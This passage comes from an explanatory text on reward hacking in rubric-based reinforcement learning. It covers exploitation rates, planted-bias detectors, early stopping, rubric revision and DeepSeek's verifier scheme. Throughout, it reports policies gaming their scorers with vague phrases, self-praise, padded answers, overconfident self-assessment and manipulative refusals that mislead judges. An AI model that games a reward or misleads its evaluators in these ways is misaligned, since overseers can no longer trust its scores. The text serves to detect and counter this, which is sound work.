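The reward rises when the policy's answers improve, but also when the policy produces more answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the average reward for answers to the fever question climbs from 0.60 to 0.75. More answers may now name the signs that call for emergency care, or more may include a vague phrase about watching for changes, which the reward model scores as if it named those signs. The reward curve is the same in both cases, and scoring answers to new prompts doesn't distinguish them either, because the reward model makes the same mistakes there.

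In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on science prompts, with a language model scoring each answer against a rubric. Late in training, two of these policies earned almost the same reward, 94.8% and 95.7%. On a separate test, a stronger model not used in training scored them at 50.4% and 57.4%.

### What to measure alongside the reward

The most direct check is to grade the policy's outputs with a stronger scorer that is kept out of training. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the rewards in their medical runs. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the policy's answers to the hard part of HealthBench. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

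A judge that is always ten points too strict produces a lower curve of the same shape, so a fixed bias can't explain curves that move in opposite directions. But the outside judge's errors may change as the policy changes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the outside score rose because the policy had learned to mislead that judge too. A fall in the outside score is a good reason to stop, but a rise does not prove that the answers are better.

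Using the outside scorer only occasionally keeps the cost manageable. Suppose a run scores 512 answers per step, and the outside scorer grades 300 answers every 25 steps, or 12 per step on average. If each outside grade costs 20 times as much as a regular score, this adds 47% to the cost of scoring. Using the outside scorer for every answer would make scoring 20 times as expensive.

Experts should read some answers as well. If a fault appears in 10% of answers, a physician who reads 30 at random has a 96% chance of seeing it. The chance falls to 45% if the fault appears in 2%. Also reading some of the highest-scoring answers improves the odds, because overrated answers are concentrated among them. Comparing answers from early and late in the run helps too, since a stock phrase that looks harmless in one answer is suspicious when it has spread to all the later ones.

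A deletion test can show, without any expert time, whether a scorer gives credit for content that isn't there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a judge that gave an answer credit for asking where a patient lived, when the answer said only that guidelines differ between regions. To measure how common this error was, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied one criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. Some of this credit may be fair if the editing left part of the content in place, but most of it probably isn't.

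Answer length is easy to record and can change how other results should be interpreted. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with fixed rubrics written by people. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the win rate corrected for length barely changed, going from 28.2% to 28.0%.

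Counting false claims requires another model to extract and check them. Both the number of false claims and their share of all claims matter. If an answer grows from 20 claims with two false ones to 40 claims with four, its error rate is unchanged, but the reader sees twice as many false statements.

### Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of two scorers

The most detailed study of these measures is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the scorer marked every answer during training, so there was no separate reward model. The weak scorer was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak scorer agreed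 with a panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong scorer agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, it scored the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. It used the same rubrics as the training scorer, so any difference in scores came from the judges and not the criteria.

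Mahmoud and colleagues summarised these differences with the *exploitation rate*. It considers only the criteria that the training scorer credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and gives the share of their weight that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Here is a small example with one fever answer:

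| Criterion | Weight | Training scorer, last checkpoint | Training scorer, now | Panel, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the emergency signs | 8 | No | Yes | All three reject |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 6 | Yes | Yes | All three accept |
| Asks the child's age | 4 | No | Yes | All three accept |
| Explains hydration | 2 | No | Yes | Two reject, one accepts |

The new credits have a total weight of 8 + 4 + 2 = 14. The panel unanimously rejects only the first, which has a weight of 8, so the exploitation rate is 8/14, or 57%. This measure is conservative because it doesn't count the hydration credit, on which the panel is split, as an error.

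The two scorers gave very different results:

| Training scorer | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak scorer, the reward rose sharply while the panel's marks levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine. Results were similar on HealthBench, which has different prompts and rubrics. The policy trained with the weak scorer peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the one trained with the strong scorer reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

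The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy is not finding more errors. If each checkpoint adds 40 points of false credit while real improvement falls from 60 points to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. This rise is still a reason to stop, but a developer should record the amount of false credit as well as the rate. The rate also counts an error only when it first appears, so it does not show how much of the current reward is false.

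The strong scorer's 15% to 21% may not all be error either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical experts, using macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and failures. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong scorer (GPT-OSS-120B) scored 80.2 and the weak scorer (GPT-4o-mini) scored 76.3. By this standard the panel was better than the weak scorer but no better than the strong one, so some of the strong scorer's credits that the panel rejected may have been right.

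The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, such as naming the emergency signs but not saying where to go. In 34.6%, the scorer gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related statement instead of the exact one, such as advice to keep the child comfortable when the criterion required advice about fluids. The weak scorer made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria with several parts into separate ones should therefore help with either scorer.

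### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A scorer can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong scorer with the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

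The judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

This is probably because of what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. It is easy to list what a good answer about fever should mention, but impossible to list every way it might mislead a parent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

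This evidence is correlational. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met, so the extra errors seem to have come mainly from making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with more balanced rubrics, which would have tested the cause directly. They also ran each configuration only once.

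The result of a comparison also depends on the instructions given to the judges. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several trained policies with the same original model under two sets of instructions. The first set, for judges without the rubric, listed conciseness as one of five qualities and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. Under the second set, one policy's win rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Before relying on such a comparison, a developer should check on a sample that its verdicts match experts' overall preferences.

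### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

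gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.4 with it, the gap is −0.5. The gap moves towards zero as the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it would write with it.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's marks, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest mark. With the weak scorer, the gap stalled or reversed partway through training, while the reward kept rising to the end.

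The method requires access to the policy's token probabilities and a rubric for each test prompt. The policy must also write good answers when it sees the rubric. It did in these experiments, where even the untrained model earned 75% of the panel's medical marks with the rubric and 25% without it. A developer with a scalar reward model and no rubrics can't use this method.

The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong scorer, the gap kept improving through the last checkpoint, but that checkpoint lost to the original model when the two were compared without the rubric.

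### Testing detectors on planted biases

In an ordinary run nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins, which makes it hard to tell whether a detector works. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL to solve this problem. One judge gives an ordinary rubric score, and a second looks for a planted feature. The policy's reward is

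reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers planted four biases, towards certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They date the start of hacking to the step at which two things have happened: the reward has pulled away from the ordinary score, and the planted feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

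Qwen3-4B was trained with each planted bias on two sets of prompts. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started earlier when the planted feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise took longest to emerge but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without a planted bias, and 36.1% after training with a bonus for self-praise.

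The detector is a language model agent that is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, measures how often that shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. General coding agents also found the hacking in all six runs, but estimated its start less accurately. A simpler monitor that read each step in isolation failed to detect it in three runs.

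All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, while real scorers have many at once.

A developer can also predict some problems before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the policy produced a worthless type of answer, such as a lone bracket, by how often the scorer accepted it. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them are lone brackets, and the scorer accepts 60% of those, about three worthless answers per step earn a reward. In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited a flaw, the first one it exploited had the highest product.

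The researchers had to plant these answers by fine-tuning, because the original policy produced only 19 of them in about 175,000 attempts. Their method therefore covers flaws the policy already shows fairly often, but not strategies it invents later. In four runs where the researchers blocked the most promising flaw, the policy exploited another one.

### Stopping early

Stopping the run is the response that takes the least work. The developer saves checkpoints regularly and keeps the one with the best outside score. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the best checkpoint scored 31.2%, compared with an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600.

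The right step at which to stop is hard to choose in advance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the start of hacking in coding tasks varied substantially between training recipes, and even between repeated runs of the same recipe, so the developer has to watch each run. Small dips in the average score can be noise. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Waiting for a decline at two or three checkpoints in a row is safer, and takes only some extra computing time if the earlier checkpoints are still available.

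Yang and colleagues also tried to delay the decline by leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no shortcut would raise the reward every time. With half the criteria left out, the late medical average rose from 28.2% to 30.1%, but the best checkpoint barely changed, from 31.2% to 31.5%. In science, the late average rose from 50.4% to 57.4% and the best checkpoint from 67.5% to 69.8%. The method needs no extra scoring, but it mostly helps developers who can't tell when to stop.

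Early stopping does little when the rubric is incomplete. Ryu and colleagues trained a policy with an ordinary rubric reward and found that its win rate against the original model fell throughout training, so there was no good checkpoint to go back to.

### Relabelling recent outputs or replacing the scorer

If the scorer detects a fault that the reward model misses, the developer should have the scorer label recent outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Regular retraining worked well in Ye and Benton's experiments, as long as the new labels included written assessments.

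The sample should include random outputs and outputs with very high rewards. After retraining the reward model, it makes sense to restart the policy from a checkpoint before the decline, so that training doesn't have to undo the bad behavior.

Relabelling doesn't help if the scorer has the same blind spot, as Liu and colleagues' scorer did with manipulative refusals. The developer then needs a better scorer or expert labels. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing the weak scorer with the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on the seven-point scale. In science, the loss fell from 1.65 points to 0.31. Even with the stronger scorer, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model in both fields.

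### Revising the rubric during training

A developer can add criteria as new faults appear. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a chemistry rubric under which an answer gets full marks for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, even if it adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Their method, OnlineRubrics, compares eight pairs of answers to each prompt during training. Each pair has one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. A language model turns the differences into about eight new criteria per prompt and adds them to the rubric.

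Compared with fixed rubrics written by people, this raised scores on expert science questions from 39.2% to 41.5% and on general requests from 61.0% to 63.2%. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.0% to 30.4%. Adding the same general criteria to every prompt worked less well and lowered the score on general requests to 59.4%.

Ryu and colleagues later compared several remedies directly, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and medical rubrics. GPT-5.4 measured the results:

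| Reward | Share of rubric weight met | Win rate against the original model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Fixed rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric with new criteria during training | 38.7% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria, necessity and accuracy | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric with heavier weights on faults to avoid | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
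| Overall preference over the original model's answer | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Rubric combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Adding new or general criteria and giving negative criteria more weight all left the answers very long and the win rate low. The reward in the last row treats the rubric score as recall. Precision is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines the two as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), the formula Arunkumar and colleagues used to score explanations.

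Suppose an answer about fever meets 60% of the rubric's weight, and five of its ten sentences are necessary and correct, for a precision of 5/10. Its reward is 0.55. If the policy adds ten sentences and only one is necessary and correct, the answer might meet 66% of the weight, but its precision falls to 6/20 and its reward drops to 0.41. An ordinary rubric reward would have risen from 0.60 to 0.66.

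Negative criteria seem to work because they are judged sentence by sentence. Asking a model directly whether each sentence was necessary and correct gave a win rate of 44.0%, compared with 4.3% for adding the same two qualities to the rubric as single criteria. The full method instead works out necessity from how much each sentence contributes to the rubric.

The win rates probably overstate the quality of the last two rewards in the table, because the judge's instructions stress accuracy and conciseness, which those rewards also favour. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are a more independent test. The policy trained with precision in its reward scored 25.2% on them, compared with 25.9% for the fixed rubric, so it lost little of the content that physicians wanted.

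Revising a rubric from the policy's own outputs may also make the criteria drift towards whatever the policy already does. Fan and Yoon therefore change the rubric only between stages of training. A model rewrites one unclear criterion at a time, and they keep each change only if it brings the scorer closer to a panel's verdicts on held-out answers and preserves the criterion's original meaning. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location".

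With Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.0% accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6% for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. But a variant of GRPO reached 13.3% without revising the rubric. A new policy trained with the final rubric from the start scored 9.0%, which suggests that the revised criteria suited the policy's errors at a particular stage. Each result comes from a single run. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training. This can be combined with any of these methods, but it can't address every fault that training will produce.

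### From symptom to action

| Symptom | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while the original scorer's marks fall | The reward model misses faults that the scorer recognises | Go back to the best checkpoint, have the scorer mark recent outputs and retrain the reward model |
| The scorer's marks rise while experts or a stronger scorer see a decline | The scorer has a blind spot | Replace the scorer or get expert labels |
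| Credit survives when the required content is deleted | The criterion is vague or the scorer is careless | Reword or split the criterion, then test a stronger scorer |
| Rubric scores rise with every judge, but comparisons without the rubric favour the original model | The rubric is incomplete | Check the comparison with experts, then reward precision or overall preference |
| Answers grow much longer and contain more false claims | The rubric mainly rewards including things | Penalise unnecessary and false sentences one by one |
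| Every automatic score rises sharply and the answers become alike | The policy may be misleading all the judges | Stop the run and have experts read the answers |

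## Repeating the cycle with the model's own scores

Each round of training needs new labels, which get more expensive as the policy improves because its remaining mistakes are harder to find. A developer can avoid much of this expense by having the reward model label the next round of data. The policy can also judge its own outputs, which makes it a *self-rewarding* model.

This cycle is risky because nothing outside it corrects its errors. Suppose a reward model overrates a vague phrase about watching for changes. Physicians labeling the next batch of answers will mark the phrase down, and the next reward model will learn to score it lower. But if the old reward model labels the batch, the new one will learn the same mistake, from answers in which the phrase is now more common.

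### Checking the checker in DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a cycle that needed no human labels in its last two rounds. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs are hard to verify because they have no final answer to check and a single wrong step can invalidate them.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The researchers then trained a generative reward model, which they call the verifier, to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. If the verifier followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference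 between its predicted score and the mathematicians' score.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the flaws a verifier reports are real. Suppose a proof divides by zero in its third step. A verifier that reports a flaw in the first step, which is correct, and scores the proof 0 still gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Mathematicians scored the first verifier's analyses to provide the training labels. The researchers then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score with invented flaws earned little or nothing.

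On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, these quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it. Some of the gain could therefore be over-optimisation, which only experts reading the new analyses could rule out.

The policy also learned to judge its own work. At first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers changed its reward to

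reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the policy's own score is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier rates its reasons highly. The policy gets a higher total reward for reporting a flaw than for not reporting it, and a higher one still for fixing it. A policy that writes a fatally flawed proof gets 0.24 if it reports the flaw accurately and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. With an accurate assessment, it gets 0.62 for a proof with minor errors and 1 for a sound proof.

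In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first, used its weights as the starting point for the policy, and then trained the policy to write proofs. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both verify and write proofs.

### The automatic labelling rule

As the proofs improved, mathematicians needed more time to find the errors. Shao and colleagues first gave them several of the verifier's analyses to speed up the work, then noticed that reviewing a reported flaw is much easier than finding one. They turned this observation into a rule:

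1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes *m* assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

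The rule works because the checks are repeated. If one check finds a certain flaw 30% of the time, eight independent checks will find it at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. But if the checks can't detect the flaw at all, repeating them won't help.

The table shows what the rule would do with eight analyses and a requirement of two valid ones. It assumes that the meta-verifier confirms every real flaw and that all valid analyses of a proof give the same score. For sound proofs, it assumes that an analysis has a 0.5% chance of reporting an invented flaw that the meta-verifier accepts:

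| Proof | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to an expert | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that one check finds 30% of the time | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| Flaw that one check finds 5% of the time | 6% | 28% | 66% |
| Flaw that no check can see | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sound proof | less than 1% | 4% | 96% |

The rule handles the first kind of flaw well and rarely labels a sound proof wrong. Most of its mistakes are proofs with subtle flaws that it labels correct, and the next verifier then trains on those labels. The meta-verifier can't catch these mistakes because it checks only the flaws that an analysis reports.

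Without the meta-verifier, invented flaws would cause many sound proofs to be rejected. Suppose 5% of analyses of sound proofs report an invented flaw, and one reported flaw is enough to reject a proof. With eight analyses per proof, 34% of sound proofs would be rejected. If the meta-verifier dismissed nine in ten of the invented flaws, the figure would fall to 4%.

Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human ones entirely.

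### The contest results and what came after

For the hardest contest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, then revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians scored the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 73.8% of the points on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

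The contest results are strong evidence that the proofs were good because people scored them. They are more convincing than an in-house test on 91 problems, where the policy beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading. But the contest results don't show how much the automatically labelled rounds helped, since the earlier rounds and the very large search also contributed.

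Contests like these no longer show the limits of AI in mathematics. During 2026 AI systems proved famous open conjectures, often with a version of the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on the company's later general-purpose model, describes a way to combine informal and formal proof. The model writes solutions in ordinary language and filters them by checking its own work. An agent then uses the remaining solutions to guide a Lean proof, and only a proof that passes the formal check counts. Where this is practical, proof becomes a verifiable task again. Medicine and writing have no equivalent of Lean, so they still depend on the kind of judgment that DeepSeekMath-V2 tried to make reliable.

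### Rejecting a proof after one objection

DeepSeek's rule lets a few confirmed objections outweigh any number of favourable analyses. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter rule that uses no meta-verifier and rejects a proof if any check reports a flaw.

Majority voting works badly here because most checks may miss the same flaw. If each check has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, at least five out of eight will find it only 6% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single check. Voting helps with flaws that most checks find. In the experiments, it made almost no difference overall, while the pessimistic rule kept improving with more checks.

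Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half and each quarter, and stops once it finds an error, so it needs at most seven checks. On 1,000 olympiad solutions graded by people, it raised the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct solutions the model accepted from 92% to 85%.

Some of those lost acceptances were correct rejections. The researchers reviewed solutions that the human graders had passed and a model had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine of 20 such solutions, a minor error in another nine, and no real error in the other two. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. A developer can therefore use the pessimistic rule with a strong verifier, but a weak one needs something like DeepSeek's meta-verifier to filter its objections.

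The extra checks require a lot of computation during a search. Huang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's procedure can take thousands of model calls for one olympiad problem, and the first round alone takes 64 × 64, or 4,096, analyses. Stopping at the first error avoids most of the checks on bad proofs, but good proofs still need all of them.

### Fields where flaws are harder to point to

A reader can often confirm a flaw in a proof by checking the line in question, and one fatal flaw invalidates the proof. This is only partly true of medical advice. It is easy to confirm that an answer about a toddler's fever recommends aspirin, but harder to confirm that it would frighten a parent unnecessarily, and two paediatricians may disagree about that. An omission has no line to check, so the reader has to know what a complete answer would contain.

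Almost any good answer is open to some objection. If each check has a 20% chance of producing a debatable complaint, the pessimistic rule with eight checks would reject 83% of good answers about fever. A developer should apply the rule only to faults that make an answer unacceptable on their own, such as a dangerous dose, and use a weighted rubric for the rest.

Developers can still check a judge's reasons as well as its verdict. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge writes its own rubric and chooses the better of two answers. During training, the same model also acts as a teacher, with access to experts' criteria for the prompt that the judge doesn't see. Each criterion is labelled with the answer it favours, and the teacher combines them into a verdict. The judge then learns from the teacher's evaluation. This discourages right verdicts for wrong reasons, much as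 DeepSeek's meta-verifier does, but experts have to supply criteria for the training prompts.

Finding a fault that every criterion misses takes different evidence. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a paper on AI agents, a model is given reports of successful and failed runs, with the failures that no existing criterion caught marked. The model then writes new criteria that should separate the failures from the successes, and sharper versions of criteria that apply to almost every run. This method directly targets the faults that existing criteria miss, but the developer has to know which runs failed. A program can often check whether an agent completed its task, but it may take a physician or the parent to recognize that an explanation to a parent failed.

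*Reward Engine* (2026) describes a useful precaution for either kind of task. It tests a reward on counterexamples before using it, and accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases. It also keeps the reward fixed while it is in use, so a policy's score can't rise just because the reward has started giving the same outputs higher scores.

### Compute as Teacher

A model can also build its own reference answer. In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the policy answers each prompt eight times. A frozen copy of the original model combines the eight answers into one reference and writes at least five yes-or-no criteria based on it. The reward for an answer is the share of these criteria it meets. For mathematics, the reward instead depends on whether the answer matches the final answer in the reference.

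This can work because a model's answers differ most where it is unsure. One answer about fever may name the emergency signs but give the wrong dose, and another may give the right dose but omit the signs. A good synthesis includes both correct parts, so it can be better than any of the eight answers.

The mathematics results support this explanation. With Qwen3-4B, combining eight answers gave 85% accuracy, compared with 81% for a majority vote. When the model saw only one earlier answer, its accuracy rose from 79% to 80%, so another try alone does not explain the gain. The synthesis disagreed with the majority on 4.8% of problems and was right in 86% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, it was right when all eight answers were wrong.

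Jayalath and colleagues then trained three small models with these rewards. The models' scores rose, in relative terms, by up to 30% on HealthBench and 33% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. In five of the six combinations of model and test, the trained model outperformed the references the original model had synthesised. For two of the three models, training with the models' own criteria worked about as well on HealthBench as training with physicians' criteria.

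However, the medical experiment depended on a much stronger model. GPT-4o applied the criteria during training and graded the final test, so both its knowledge and its biases could have influenced the result. The mathematics experiment is better evidence of self-improvement, because a program compared the answers during training and the final accuracy was measured against an answer key. But the models were trained and tested on the same 500 problems, so even though they didn't see the answer key in training, the experiment doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to new problems.

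Training eventually stopped helping because the policy's answers became too similar. If all eight answers give the right dose, there is nothing to correct, but if they all give the same wrong dose, the reference will probably repeat the error and the criteria may reward it.

### What Kimi and DeepSeek do

Large developers already use models to judge their own outputs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that gave itself feedback on its answers to open-ended questions by voting over several of its own verdicts. A majority vote over six verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 87.0% to 89.6%.

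The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives more detail. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then compares them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity, and people write others for particular kinds of instruction. To discourage reward hacking, one rule forbids opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and another forbids explaining why the answer is good. The second rule would penalise the kind of self-justification that misled the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

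Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge on collections of preferences. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating the judge with the policy's answers to verifiable tasks, where they knew which answers were right. They expect this to also improve its judgment of creative writing and other subjective work. That requires scoring skill to carry over between tasks, and the results on research proposals in *TASTE* give reason to doubt that it does.

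K2 won 85.0% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, but a language model judged them, and Liu and colleagues' policy also scored high on Arena-Hard with manipulative refusals. Human votes are better evidence, and in July 2025 K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. People evidently liked its answers, though the ranking doesn't show how much the self-judging contributed.

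Moonshot also acknowledges that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics penalise hedging and favour a single clear answer. Overconfidence may only be annoying in casual conversation, but a parent deciding whether to go to hospital needs to know when the advice is uncertain.

*Kimi K3* (2026) introduces the company's next model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, its judge is an agent that writes a rubric and ranks the answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. A simple knockout finds the best of 16 answers in 15 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 120.

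DeepSeek-V4 goes furthest in merging the policy and the judge. For hard-to-verify tasks, its developers replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a generative reward model. Reinforcement learning trains it to answer and to judge with rubrics at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* credits this arrangement with robust scoring and good results from a small, varied set of human labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that DeepSeek and Moonshot don't report whether the judges in K2, K3 and V4 are calibrated.

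When one model is both policy and judge, the judge can improve along with the policy, but each update that changes the answers also changes the judge. If the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the answers may be better or the judge may be more lenient. Scoring the same answers with a frozen earlier version helps to tell which happened, although it can't reveal a fault that both versions miss. The judge may also favour its own wording, as many language models do.

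A model that writes its own rubric can also inflate its score by choosing trivial criteria, such as "mentions the child's fever", and then meeting them all. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) counters this by also scoring each answer against a rubric from *OpenRubrics* that the model did not write.

### Whether the cycle can exceed its scorer

A policy can write better answers than its scorer could. This is common among people too, since an editor can improve a novelist's work without being able to write the novel. A reward model might also judge more accurately than the scorer that labelled its training data, but this is harder to achieve because the reward model has to be right where its labels are wrong.

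The usual argument for the first is that checking is easier than producing. DeepSeekMath-V2 supports this, since a policy trained with a verifier's scores wrote proofs that mathematicians scored highly. But the untrained policy judged its own proofs poorly, and DeepSeek needed expert scores for both the proofs and the analyses before it could automate the labelling. Song and colleagues likewise found that several small models had no advantage at judging their own answers.

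More computation can make the scores better than any single judgment. Eight checks find flaws that one check usually misses, and a new verifier trained on the combined result may learn to find them in one attempt. Eight checks by that verifier can then find still subtler flaws. How far this cycle can improve the verifier depends on whether it misses different flaws on each check or the same ones every time. Suppose one check finds 30% of all flaws. If it has a 30% chance of finding each flaw, eight checks will find about 94%. If it has a 60% chance with half of them and no chance with the rest, eight checks will find only about 50%, and further checks will add almost nothing. The verifier's average success rate is the same in both cases, so it is worth measuring how many known flaws remain after repeated checks.

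A third argument is *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in 2023. In their experiments, GPT-4 outperformed the much smaller models that had labelled its training data, but it gained far less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which of the tasks tested is the closest to training a reward model.

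This may be because the strong model can already do the task, so the labels only need to specify which task to do. The model can ignore the scorer's random errors, but it may learn the systematic ones, and then it will be no more accurate than the scorer.

In Meta's RLLM study, a reward model may have outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, the model that scored its training data. But if GPT-OSS-120B was given reference answers when it scored that data, the reward model was trained on better judgments than the ones it was compared with.

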